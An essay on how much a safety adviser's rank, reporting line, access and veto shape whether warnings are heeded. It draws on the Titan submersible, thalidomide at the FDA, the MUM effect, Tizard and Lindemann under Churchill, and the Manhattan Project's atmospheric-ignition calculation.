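# Where technical risk authority sits in a hierarchy, and whether its warnings are heeded

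## What technical authority is and how a warning can fail

Organisations that run dangerous technology usually employ people to judge whether it is safe enough to use. Navies, space agencies, banks and companies that build artificial intelligence have them. These people work inside a hierarchy, and what happens to their warnings depends partly on whom they answer to, whom they may speak to and whether they can refuse approval. It is harder to establish how much these things matter compared with the strength of the evidence or the temperament of the person in charge.

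OceanGate, a small American company, is one example. In January 2018 it was preparing Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, to take paying clients to the wreck of the Titanic. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, later testified that he had warned that Titan was unsafe (Michigan Public, 2025). In an inspection report completed on 18 January (OceanGate, 2018), he wrote that offcuts from the hull had visible voids and separated layers, and he asked for a scan of the whole hull before anyone dived in it. The next day he argued his case to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, for two hours. Four days later the company fired him, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). The hull cracked in 2019, and OceanGate built a second one, also of carbon fibre, which imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four others.

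### The parts of authority

Technical risk authority is the recognised right to judge whether a technology is safe enough and to have that judgement count in the decision. A person can hold some parts of this authority without the rest. Lochridge had a director's title and two hours with the chief executive, but no power to keep people out of the hull.

*Rank* is a person's grade in the hierarchy. The *reporting line* is the chain of superiors a person answers to, who decide that person's pay, budget and promotion. *Independence* is freedom from the people whose schedule, budget or profit a warning would hurt. A separate reporting line helps but does not guarantee independence, since a safety officer with a separate boss may still own shares in the company. *Access* is the ability to put a warning to the final decision-maker without an intermediary's permission. A *veto* is the power to stop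 an action, not just advise against it. The *burden of proof* is the duty to make the case before the decision, which the procedure assigns either to those who say the thing is safe or to those who say it is not.

Two common procedures change these parts. A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a safety requirement, so it weakens a veto. A formal dissent is a recorded disagreement that superiors must carry up the hierarchy and answer, so people who otherwise have no access get some.

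Here is an invented company that builds rocket engines:

```
Board of directors
├── Board safety committee
│   └── Independent reviewer
└── Chief executive ........ outside professor (an old friend)
    └── Programme director (owns schedule and budget)
        ├── Vice-president for safety
        └── Test-stand inspector
```

Four people at the company look after safety, each with limited authority. The vice-president for safety outranks almost everyone on the site, but the programme director sets the vice-president's bonus and reads every safety memo before the chief executive does. The vice-president therefore has rank but lacks independence and direct access to the chief executive. The inspector is a junior employee who can veto an engine test by refusing to sign a form, but the rulebook allows this only when a gauge reads outside a written limit. This puts the burden of proof on the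 inspector, who can do nothing about a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the limits. The independent reviewer answers to the board's committee and need not fear the programme director, but can only advise, and hears of a problem only if somebody mentions it. The professor can telephone the chief executive any evening but has no right to see the test data.

Real organisations have combinations just as odd. In 1960 Frances Kelsey was the newest medical reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. Her supervisors gave her the application for thalidomide because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy, as she recalled in her account for the FDA. She had little rank, but she was independent of the manufacturer, Merrell, and the rules favoured her. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, companies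 had to supply evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. She wrote to Merrell in May 1961, "The burden of proof that the drug is safe ... lies with the applicant," in a letter quoted in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

The rule's weakness was that approval was automatic if sixty days passed without an objection. To prevent this, Kelsey and her colleagues had to find the application incomplete and give written reasons each time Merrell resubmitted it, and they did. Thalidomide, which had been on sale in Europe since about 1957, turned out to cause severe birth defects.

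OceanGate had the opposite arrangement, with wide powers on paper. Under its safety manual, a "mission director" could cancel any dive, and a dive had to be cancelled after three significant safety problems, or "strikes". The U.S. Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled because of three strikes. The manual also provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify anyone who had held the job. Several employees thought of Rush as the safety officer by default. The mission director also reported directly to Rush, so in practice the director could do little more than advise him to cancel a dive.

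### Four points at which a warning can fail

A warning can fail because nobody voices it, because someone softens or blocks it on its way up, because the decision-maker doesn't believe it, or because the decision-maker believes it but gives more weight to something else. These failures need different remedies. A veto doesn't help someone who is afraid to speak, and protection from dismissal does little when the boss has understood the warning and decided to accept the risk.

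Psychologists have studied silence more directly than the other failures. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran the classic experiment in 1970, and *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes its design and results. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task (comparing deodorants, according to *The MUM Effect*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab), a second experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should call home, where either good or bad news was waiting. Both experimenters then left, and the missing participant, who was actually an accomplice, soon walked in.

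Thirty-five of the 36 participants said that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 per cent also said so, but when it was bad, only 26 per cent did, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything more about the call. The gap is striking because the participants had not caused the news and had no career at stake. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

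In a 1972 follow-up with Mary Conlee, they varied who came back into the room. When it was a neutral third party, 85 per cent of participants described the news, whether good or bad. When it was the person concerned, participants always passed on good news but passed on bad news only half the time. The reluctance was about facing the person the news would hurt. For a safety warning, that person is often the manager whose launch or product will be delayed, who also most needs to hear the warning.

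Researchers still disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. In an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson that The Decision Lab describes, people were slower to deliver a bad test result only when they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests they were managing appearances. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine knowing that a close friend had failed an exam. Among the 309 whose answers he analysed, reluctance was linked far more closely to the fear of distressing the friend than to the fear of blame. The first study measured behaviour and the second measured reported feelings, so they may both be right. If so, a rule against punishing messengers removes only part of the problem. Still, the fear of blame has some basis. In experiments reported by The Psychologist, people who imagined receiving a bad biopsy result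 had a lower opinion of the nurse who delivered it, but not of the nurse who only booked the next appointment.

None of these participants had a job that required them to report bad news, which may matter a good deal. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who were told to pass budget decisions down to supervisors. The students chose to deliver refusals face to face, although the researchers had expected them to use memos. An explicit duty to report may therefore weaken the effect, but the bad news in that study went down to people with less power. Reporting it upwards looks harder. *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication* reports that people who more readily accept hierarchy communicate less with their superiors (a correlation of −0.32), but not significantly less with their subordinates. *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare* found that 41 per cent of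 these managers were often silent, most commonly out of fear.

A warning can weaken as people pass it up the hierarchy. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility in 1986 about four habits: passing on only some of the information they received, summarising it with a changed emphasis, withholding useful parts and altering the content. Employees who trusted their supervisors did less of this, and employees unsure of their own role did more. A warning can be lost without bad intent, because a reasonable summary may drop one qualification, and after three such summaries the message may no longer contain any cause for concern.

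Sometimes a warning fails because a message goes missing. After his dismissal, Lochridge complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA. An investigator there emailed the Coast Guard about the case in February 2018, but a later forensic search established that the email never arrived. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. OceanGate sued Lochridge that June, and he withdrew the complaint in December.

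A warning can fail because the decision-maker doesn't believe it, even when the person giving it is independent and has direct access. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible dived in Titan and heard sharp cracks like gunshots. He wrote directly to Rush that the sounds suggested a local flaw in the hull, and then asked what would make Rush call off further dives. Rush replied that he planned as many as five more, to collect acoustic data.

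Overruling a warning is different in principle from disbelieving it. In July 2021 the motors for Titan's drop weights failed at about 3,800 metres, and the mission director repeatedly told the crew to jettison the whole weight tray and come up. Rush overruled the director because there was no spare tray and losing this one might disrupt later expeditions. He proposed sitting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until the emergency weights corroded free, and abandoned this plan only after the crew had managed to drop weights without losing the tray. In many cases an outsider cannot tell overruling from disbelief, since a manager who has overruled a warning has good reason to say afterwards that the evidence looked weak.

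A warning counts as heeded if it changes the decision or causes a real check, whether or not it proves right. Even OceanGate heeded one in the spring of 2019. Its director of engineering, by his own testimony, refused to approve the Titanic expedition because the hull was flexing too much, and Rush scheduled more test dives. On 29 May a pilot inspecting the hull found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate fired the director in July. The company had the same chief executive and reporting lines as when it fired Lochridge the year before, so the organisation chart alone cannot explain why it heeded this warning. Rush may have heeded it because he had asked for the director's approval, which briefly put the burden of proof on those who wanted to dive.

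### Why disasters make a biased sample

Most of what we know about safety warnings comes from inquiries held after accidents. Suppose an adviser reviews 1,000 planned operations, ten of which have a fatal flaw.

| | Adviser objects | Adviser does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would end in disaster | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would end safely | 171 | 819 | 990 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Suppose an adviser objects to 180 of 1,000 operations, and managers overrule every objection. Ten operations end in disaster, and investigators find that the adviser had warned against nine of them. Although 171 of the 180 objections (95 per cent) were false alarms, the adviser looks prescient if investigators examine only the disasters. An adviser who objected to all 1,000 operations would look even better, having warned against all ten.

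If the managers heed a third of the objections, chosen at random, they cancel 60 operations. Three of these would have killed people and 57 would have gone well, but nobody can tell which, because none took place. Seven disasters still happen, six of them after managers overruled a warning. A historian working from the inquiries would conclude that the organisation's managers never heed warnings.

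The adviser is still useful, even though most of the objections are false alarms. An operation the adviser objects to has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, against about 0.1 per cent for one that passes without objection. Heeding every objection would mean 19 needless cancellations for each disaster prevented, which is worthwhile if the disaster would be the loss of a crew, but not if it would be a damaged pump.

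Hindsight also distorts how we judge warnings. Lochridge's report listed 26 components that needed attention, including missing anodes, parts held on with zip ties and a cabin floor that gave off toxic fumes when burned. A reader who knows the outcome looks first at the hull. Lochridge did give the hull its own page and warned of fatigue from repeated pressure cycles. But in December 2018 Rush took that hull to 3,939 metres alone, and the company announced that the dive had "completely" validated its engineering. Anyone listing false alarms that winter could have included Lochridge's warning, because the crack did not appear until five months after the dive.

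Kelsey's case also looks neater in hindsight than it was. Her first objection was that Merrell's clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. Her next concerned nerve damage in adults, which she had read about in a medical journal, and that led her to ask about use in pregnancy. She had not foreseen missing limbs, and said so. Her refusal is famous because other countries had sold the drug and the harm showed up there. If every regulator had refused it, thalidomide would be a forgotten sedative, and her refusal would look like a junior official's delay over paperwork. Most heeded warnings have no such comparison to show what they prevented.

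Whether managers heeded a warning and whether it was right are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. Warnings that are ignored and wrong are probably common, but hardly anyone writes about them. Examples of warnings that were heeded but wrong are easier to find. Early in 1976, a flu virus thought to descend from the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The government responded with a national vaccination programme. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), by two insiders, draws lessons from it for later pandemic planning. The pandemic never came, but officials were not necessarily wrong to act, because a warning that something might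 happen can be sound even when it does not.

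## British science advisers and Churchill, 1935 to 1943

Two scientists, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, competed to advise the British government on air war from 1935 until the middle of the Second World War. Neither ever had a veto, and each had influence only as long as people in power listened to him. Lindemann replaced Tizard as the more influential adviser in 1940, when Winston Churchill became prime minister. They often disagreed in writing, so each man's advice can be compared with what happened.

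Tizard and Lindemann had met as students in Berlin in 1908 and stayed friends for over 25 years. By 1934 Tizard, a chemist, was rector of Imperial College London and had been a senior civil servant. Lindemann held the chair of physics at Oxford, had a large private income and was a close friend of Churchill, who was then out of office and attacking the government for neglecting Britain's defences. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960) describes Tizard as exerting influence through the "closed politics" of official committees and Lindemann through the "open politics" of Society and Parliament.

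### The air defence committee and radar

In 1934 the Air Ministry set up a small committee under Tizard to consider whether science could help defend Britain against bombers. According to the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* (1960), the committee could only advise, and hardly anyone in government took an interest in it. Tizard insisted on choosing his scientific colleagues. He wanted people whom the armed forces would understand and trust, so he picked A. V. Hill, a physiologist with a Nobel Prize and a good record as a soldier in the First World War, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had been a naval officer.

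The case for radar in early 1935 rested on a few primitive experiments, and decisive ones were months away, perhaps a year. The committee reasoned that waiting for proof would gain little, because Britain had no other defence in prospect. It gave radar priority and began preparing officers to use it before anyone had shown that it would work.

Ministers had grown tired of Churchill's speeches and offered him a seat on a more senior committee on air defence. He accepted on condition that he could keep criticising them in public and that Lindemann could join Tizard's committee. Lindemann arrived in July 1935 and immediately attacked the committee's priorities. He wanted more work on detecting aircraft by their infra-red radiation and on "aerial mines", according to a summary of a second lecture by Snow (1961), in *The Policy clash*.

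Snow first portrayed Lindemann as wrong about radar, but later softened this account. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* reports that he conceded Lindemann may have seen radar's importance from the start, but still held that Lindemann had almost crippled it by putting his own devices first. The historian Kevin Ruane (2022) also counts Lindemann among radar's supporters in the 1930s. The dispute was therefore probably about how to divide money and effort, which is harder to settle than whether a device works because no experiment can decide it.

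Hill and Blackett ended the quarrel in 1936 by resigning. The air minister then dissolved the committee and re-formed it with both of them but without Lindemann. Committee members had no formal power to exclude a colleague, but the minister needed Hill and Blackett more than Lindemann, and Churchill had no office from which to protect his friend. Four years later Churchill watched the finished system direct the Battle of Britain. In a passage quoted by Science Museum curator Andrew Nahum (2022), he wrote that Britain's fighters would have achieved nothing without it.

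### Lindemann's place beside Churchill

Churchill returned to government in September 1939 as head of the Admiralty, the navy's ministry, and immediately created a Statistical Branch, "S-Branch", under Lindemann. Officials objected that every department already had its own statisticians. Churchill answered that this was why he needed a central body, and they gave way. Nahum explains that Churchill suspected departments of padding their estimates of food, munitions and production to be on the safe side, and wanted figures from people with no reason to pad them. When he became prime minister in May 1940, Lindemann and the branch moved with him to Downing Street.

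Few technical advisers can have had better access than Lindemann. The appointments book for Chequers, the prime minister's country house, lists him there almost every weekend, including those when only family came, and he and Churchill often sat up until three in the morning. He saw decoded German signals and commented on secret papers that had nothing to do with science. According to Ruane, he sent Churchill more than 2,000 minutes (short internal memoranda) between 1940 and 1945. "Prof 10 lines please" was a regular request from Churchill. According to the catalogue of Lindemann's papers, the Centre for Scientific Archives' *Lindemann Frederick Alexander Vol2* (2024), S-Branch's work reached Churchill as a personal minute from Lindemann, often with a draft order for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned.

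Advice can be distorted even when it passes through few people on its way to a leader. Madhusree Mukerjee's *The Most Powerful Scientist Ever* draws on the memoirs of two economists who worked in S-Branch. Donald MacDougall recalled that Lindemann cut weeks of research down to ten lines by removing spare words, lesser arguments and "many qualifications", which at first worried the staff. Roy Harrod wrote that their duty was to brief Churchill against the departments along "the lines of his own thinking". The departments had to give S-Branch their figures but could not see its calculations, so they could not answer its criticisms. Lindemann was independent of the departments, as Churchill had wanted, but nobody was in a position to check his work.

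Tizard was by then scientific adviser to the Chief of the Air Staff, the head of the Royal Air Force, and worked under his rival. He wrote in 1940 that "the man with the wrong ideas" had all of Churchill's drive and enthusiasm behind him. He resigned that June. Later that summer he took Britain's radar secrets to the United States, where Vannevar Bush was gaining similar access to President Roosevelt, but he never regained his old position at home.

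### The Butt report

In 1941 Lindemann used his position to bring Churchill unwelcome news about Britain's night bombing of Germany. The RAF judged the results largely by what crews reported on their return, but some aircraft now carried cameras that took a picture as the bombs fell. Lindemann had his secretary, the economist David Bensusan-Butt, compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims.

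Butt reported on 18 August 1941 that, of the aircraft the RAF had recorded as attacking their target in June and July, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr, the industrial region that mattered most. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. The figures also left out bombers that had turned back or got lost.

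Senior air officers said that the statistics were faulty. In September they calculated, from the damage that German raids had done to British cities, that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. Churchill doubted it, and the Air Staff then claimed only that bombing would weaken Germany enough for the army to return to the Continent. Bomber Command, which ran the RAF's raids, kept its planned share of war production.

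Butt's finding probably could not have travelled up through the RAF, because every officer on that route had either ordered the raids or flown them. Butt had no air force career to lose, and his report had to pass only through Lindemann, to whom he answered, to reach the prime minister. The report was heeded in the sense that it changed policy. A sceptic of bombing would have hoped that Britain would build fewer bombers if crews could not find a factory, but Lindemann and the Air Staff concluded that the crews should aim at larger targets.

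### The arithmetic of the dehousing minute

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to attack the morale of German civilians by bombing the built-up areas of cities. Critics were publicly asking whether the bombers were worth their cost. Ten days later Hill, by then a member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Britain had lost about as much production in its worst month of German bombing as it did over the Easter holidays, and that most British bombs "hit nothing of importance".

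Lindemann, who had become Lord Cherwell the year before, sent Churchill his answer, the "dehousing" minute, on 30 March. It drew on raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where one ton of bombs had on average demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. He estimated that a new bomber would survive about 14 missions and carry about three tons of bombs on each. He expected 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943 and assumed that half of their bombs would hit built-up areas.

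```
14 missions × 3 tons              = about 40 tons per bomber
10,000 bombers × 40 tons          = 400,000 tons
half of this on built-up areas    = 200,000 tons
200,000 tons × 100 to 200 people  = 20 to 40 million people homeless
```

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Lindemann concluded that bombing could make most of them, a third of the German population, homeless. He added that people seemed to mind losing a house more than losing friends or even relatives, and that there was "little doubt" this would break the spirit of the people.

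The multiplication is correct, but several of the numbers used were weak. The top of the range is nearly twice the population of the towns, because the calculation assumes that every bomb fell on houses that were still standing. Lindemann's assumption that half the bombs would land on built-up areas is also hard to reconcile with his own secretary's finding, seven months earlier, that only one in four attacking aircraft over Germany came within five miles of its target. He was counting on new navigational equipment to improve accuracy.

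Tizard wrote to Lindemann on 15 April, disputing his assumptions. He expected 7,000 bombers by the date given, not 10,000. The new navigational aids would not be ready before 1943, and probably no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. He put the tonnage landing on target at no more than 50,000, which at Lindemann's own rate would make between 5 and 10 million people homeless. This was far short of what Lindemann had promised in his minute, and Tizard warned that the War Cabinet might reach the wrong decision if it relied on the paper. He judged the estimate of destruction to be about five times too high. Blackett calculated separately that it was about six times too high.

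Lindemann replied that he had meant the figures for the prime minister's benefit, not for statistical analysis, and that the effect would be catastrophic even if the numbers fell short. This missed Tizard's point. Both men accepted that bombing would do great harm to Germany, but they disagreed about how much of Britain's limited production should go on it, and a factor of five matters a great deal to that decision. Tizard thought a much smaller offensive would tie down as many German guns and fighters. Blackett wanted long-range aircraft for the war against submarines.

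Lindemann's claim about morale was also poorly supported. He had drawn on a survey of Hull and Birmingham that the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman carried out to answer questions he had set, but he sent his minute nine days before they issued their report. They had found anxiety in the two towns, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health.

Neither of the main critics was disinterested. Blackett had made his name by working out statistically how to use anti-aircraft guns and then submarine-hunting aircraft. According to Nahum, the general in charge of the guns complained when Blackett left that someone had stolen his "magician". But by the spring of 1942 Blackett worked for the navy, which wanted the bombers under dispute, and he also objected to bombing civilians on principle. An airman could dismiss his estimate as special pleading, even if the calculation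 was sound. Tizard had a well-known grudge against Lindemann.

The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to consider the competing views, and he reported on 20 May, five weeks after Tizard's letter. Singleton doubted that Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out on land. The offensive went ahead. By the definition used earlier, the objections arguably count as heeded, since an outsider examined the question. But the dispute was about bomb tonnages and hit rates, and Singleton, a lawyer, based his conclusion on the Russian front and German willpower.

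After the war, the official bombing survey found that Lindemann's estimates had been ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). Tizard and Blackett had both underestimated the error. Tizard also said that Britain had used more manpower and resources on the bombing than Germany had lost in manpower from the damage. That comparison is less certain because it seems to leave out the German guns and fighters that the raids tied down, a benefit Tizard had acknowledged in 1942.

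### Snow's "scientific overlord" and his critics

Most people who know this story know it from Snow, who had recruited scientists for war work. He told it in three lectures at Harvard in 1960 and published them the next year as *Science and Government*. Snow argued that in advanced countries a handful of people make the gravest choices in secret, and that they usually cannot judge the technical arguments for themselves. A lone scientist among non-scientists then has too much power, he wrote, and "it is dangerous whoever he is". Snow said that the atmosphere of 1942 had a faint smell of a witch hunt and that people called Tizard a defeatist.

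Snow was open about his sympathies. He admired Tizard, who had agreed before his death that Snow should write about him, and Tizard's family gave Snow the private papers he relied on. Blackett, Snow's other hero, had published an attack on the bombing policy earlier in 1960. Much of the early history was therefore written by the side that lost the 1942 argument over bombing.

The main objection is that the minute came six weeks after the area bombing directive, so it cannot have caused the directive. Richard Langworth makes this point in *Frederick Lindemann*, a defence of Churchill against a podcast that had relied on Snow. He notes that the Air Staff worked out the policy in late 1941 and that the War Cabinet approved it in February 1942, though he accepts that the minute strengthened the case. He adds that Churchill had several scientific advisers and that Lindemann himself had brought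 some of his opponents to Churchill's notice. Lindemann also did not get everything he wanted, since, as Langworth points out, anti-submarine forces eventually got enough bombers to clear the approaches to Britain by the end of 1943.

Lindemann seems to have helped protect a policy of bombing cities that others had made. The chronology clearly contradicts the popular account that he talked Churchill into it, although the historian Lisa Jardine still wrote in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values that he persuaded Churchill to adopt the strategy. The policy had been agreed in principle but was still short of aircraft, and in March 1942 the other services were criticising the bomber offensive. The air minister and Portal were therefore delighted with Lindemann's minute, even though they had reservations about whether the RAF could achieve what it described.

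Witnesses close to Churchill differ on how much influence Lindemann had. Jock Colville, Churchill's private secretary, wrote that people were wrong to suppose a favourite could "get something through", because Churchill gave way only to arguments that impressed him. Lord Moran, his doctor, could not imagine Churchill listening to any other scientist. The two accounts are compatible, since Churchill may well have insisted on being convinced, and Lindemann was usually the person present to convince him on scientific questions.

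The atomic bomb might have been a better example for Snow. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt proposed a joint Anglo-American project to build one. Lindemann wanted Britain to have the weapon for itself, and Churchill turned the offer down. Ruane writes that most other government scientists thought Lindemann far too optimistic about what Britain could do alone, but Churchill did not ask them. A year later even Lindemann accepted that Britain needed a partner, but by then the Americans would accept Britain only as a junior partner.

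The other example began late in 1942, when MacDougall worried that Britain's food stocks might run dangerously low. He calculated that cutting sailings to the Indian Ocean to 60 per cent of their usual number would protect them, but advised Lindemann to propose 80 per cent on the grounds that nobody would agree to 60. Lindemann preferred to ask for 40 to 50 per cent and let the military argue him up to 60. On 2 January 1943 he sent Churchill a minute with several options, the most drastic of which cut the 90 monthly sailings to 40 for six months. The minute said this would bring in an extra 3.5 million tons of imports, although a more careful estimate would have given about 2 million, and it mentioned no harm to people around the Indian Ocean. Churchill circled that option and wrote, "We must go for A."

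Lindemann had padded his request because he expected an opponent to argue it down. That might have worked in an ordinary committee, but his minute went straight to Churchill, who made the decision. The cut was deeper than Lindemann's own staff had thought necessary and twice as long as the shortest option. The shipping ministry warned Churchill of "violent changes and perhaps cataclysms" in the trade of many countries. Famine struck Bengal and several British territories around the Indian Ocean that year. Historians usually blame drought, wartime inflation, hoarding and the army's purchases of grain. Mukerjee argues that the timing suggests the shipping cut contributed too. Langworth rejects her wider case against Lindemann over Bengal and says little connects him with the decisions on famine relief, but he does not discuss the January minute.

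Snow's remedy was to put more scientists at every level of government. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough accepted almost all of Snow's story but not this remedy. In *Salesmen in Power* (The Spectator, 1961), he pointed out that plenty of non-scientists had also doubted the bombing policy. In his view, Lindemann won because he was good at putting a complicated proposal into a form that would sell, while his opponents, as Snow admitted, had no equally simple alternative. Tizard's three corrections to a calculation were less memorable than the prospect of leaving a third of Germany homeless.

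### R. V. Jones and the German beams

Reginald Jones was a 28-year-old physicist in Air Ministry intelligence when Churchill sent for him on 21 June 1940. He had concluded that German bombers were steering by narrow radio beams, which would let them find British targets in the dark. He had pieced this together from a decoded message that gave a map position in England, some remarks by prisoners, and a radio receiver from a crashed bomber that was far more sensitive than landing required. Senior people doubted him. The country's leading expert on radio waves held that waves this short would not bend far enough round the earth to reach England from Germany, and Tizard thought the excitement unnecessary.

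By his own account, Jones thought the summons to Downing Street was a practical joke and arrived nearly half an hour late. He found ministers and air marshals discussing the beams without much grasp of the evidence, and when Churchill asked him about a detail, he offered to tell the story from the beginning. He spoke for about twenty minutes, and Churchill then ordered action, including a flight to look for the beams. That afternoon the radio expert repeated his objection at the Air Ministry, and someone proposed cancelling the flight. Jones answered that he had heard the prime minister order it and would make sure Churchill learned who had cancelled it. The aircraft took off that night and found two beams crossing near Derby, where Rolls-Royce made the engines for Britain's fighters.

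Jones had little rank and no veto, but for one afternoon he was able to use Churchill's authority to protect a test. It helped that the test needed only a single flight, which could settle by the next morning whether the beams existed. Checking Tizard's objections of 1942 would have taken a year or more of bombing. Tizard also didn't get the hearing that Jones got. His letter about the minute went to Lindemann, whose figures he was disputing.

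The episode does not fit well with Snow's portrayal of Lindemann and Tizard. Lindemann, who had taught Jones at Oxford, told Churchill about the beams after Jones had talked him out of the same objection about the curvature of the earth. The two were on easy terms. In *The Intelligence War and the Royal Air Force*, a lecture given many years later, Jones recalled Lindemann boasting that he had written to the Air Ministry to mock its slowness. Without Lindemann's private access to Churchill, Jones would have had to persuade the sceptics first. Tizard, who was right about radar and would be right about the bombing figures, was wrong this time, and he resigned the same day. His mistake is a stronger argument against relying on one scientist than anything in Lindemann's character.

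Jones later had to argue against Lindemann, who had introduced him to Churchill. By June 1943 Jones believed that the Germans were developing a long-range rocket, the future V-2, at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Lindemann thought the objects in the reconnaissance photographs might be dummies, meant to distract Britain from some other weapon. Churchill heard them both at a meeting on 29 June. Jones replied that a hoax would make no sense, because if it worked it would lead Britain to bomb a genuine and important research station. By Jones's account, Churchill was delighted and reminded Lindemann of the introduction. The RAF bombed Peenemünde in August.

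Lindemann was partly right even then. British experts had described a rocket weighing 60 tons or more, which he considered impractical, and the real one weighed about 13 tons. He had also expected a pilotless aircraft, and the V-1 flying bomb reached London in June 1944, three months before the first V-2. Most of the detail about both meetings comes from Jones, who told these stories often and well and may have embellished the dialogue over time. The evidence for the search flight and the raid on Peenemünde does not depend on his memory. In 1943, unlike in 1942, Churchill had Lindemann and his critic answer each other in front of him before he decided.

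## Atomic scientists and the American government, 1942 to 1950

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, had access to President Roosevelt through his official post, whereas Lindemann's access to Churchill came from friendship. From June 1941 Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed most American military research and reported directly to Roosevelt. He had a budget, a staff and a recognised place in the government, none of which depended on Roosevelt enjoying his company.

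The idea of an atomic bomb had reached Roosevelt earlier, in October 1939, when Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew him, briefed him on a letter from Albert Einstein. The letter warned that such a bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning (Department of Energy, 2010). The committee that Roosevelt then set up achieved little. When the British sent it their report on how to make a bomb, its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had responded, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Ord blames Bush as well as Briggs for the slow start. Direct access to the president was not much use while the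 committee's scientists had not seen the British report.

Over the next eight years, physicists from this project gave the American government a series of warnings. Several of the same people were involved repeatedly, but the warnings went through very different routes, which makes it easier to see how much the route mattered.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for it to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

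Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, his superior and the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton met him at the station and drove him to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Compton was also a leading authority on how very hot gas loses energy by radiation, which turned out to be central to the question.

Compton later wrote that he thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk exploding the air or the sea. He told Oppenheimer that without a firm conclusion that the bombs could not do this, they "must never be made" (quoted in Chibber, 2015, *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*). That put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to build the bomb. But Compton published his account in 1956, when everybody knew that the air had not caught fire.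 He could easily have remembered himself as firmer than he was, because the rule had never required him to give up the bomb.

The calculation compared two rates. One was the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy at a given temperature. The other was the rate at which the hot air would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. (Deep inside a star the radiation escapes only very slowly, which helps the star to stay hot.) The physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

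```
safety factor = energy lost by radiation ÷ energy released by fusion
```

If it is above 1, the air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it and the reaction dies out.

Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first version. He recalled in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered to go to Michigan, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller later wrote up the full argument with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a secret report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They supposed any two nuclei fused if they collided hard enough, and each fusion released the most energy possible, 17.7 million electronvolts.

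Even on these assumptions, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. But it fell as the air got hotter, dropping to about 1.6 just beyond 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Teller and his colleagues called this fall "disquieting" in a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

A bomb heats the air only to a few million degrees, where the margin against a reaction that would end life on earth is far larger. The three physicists estimated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

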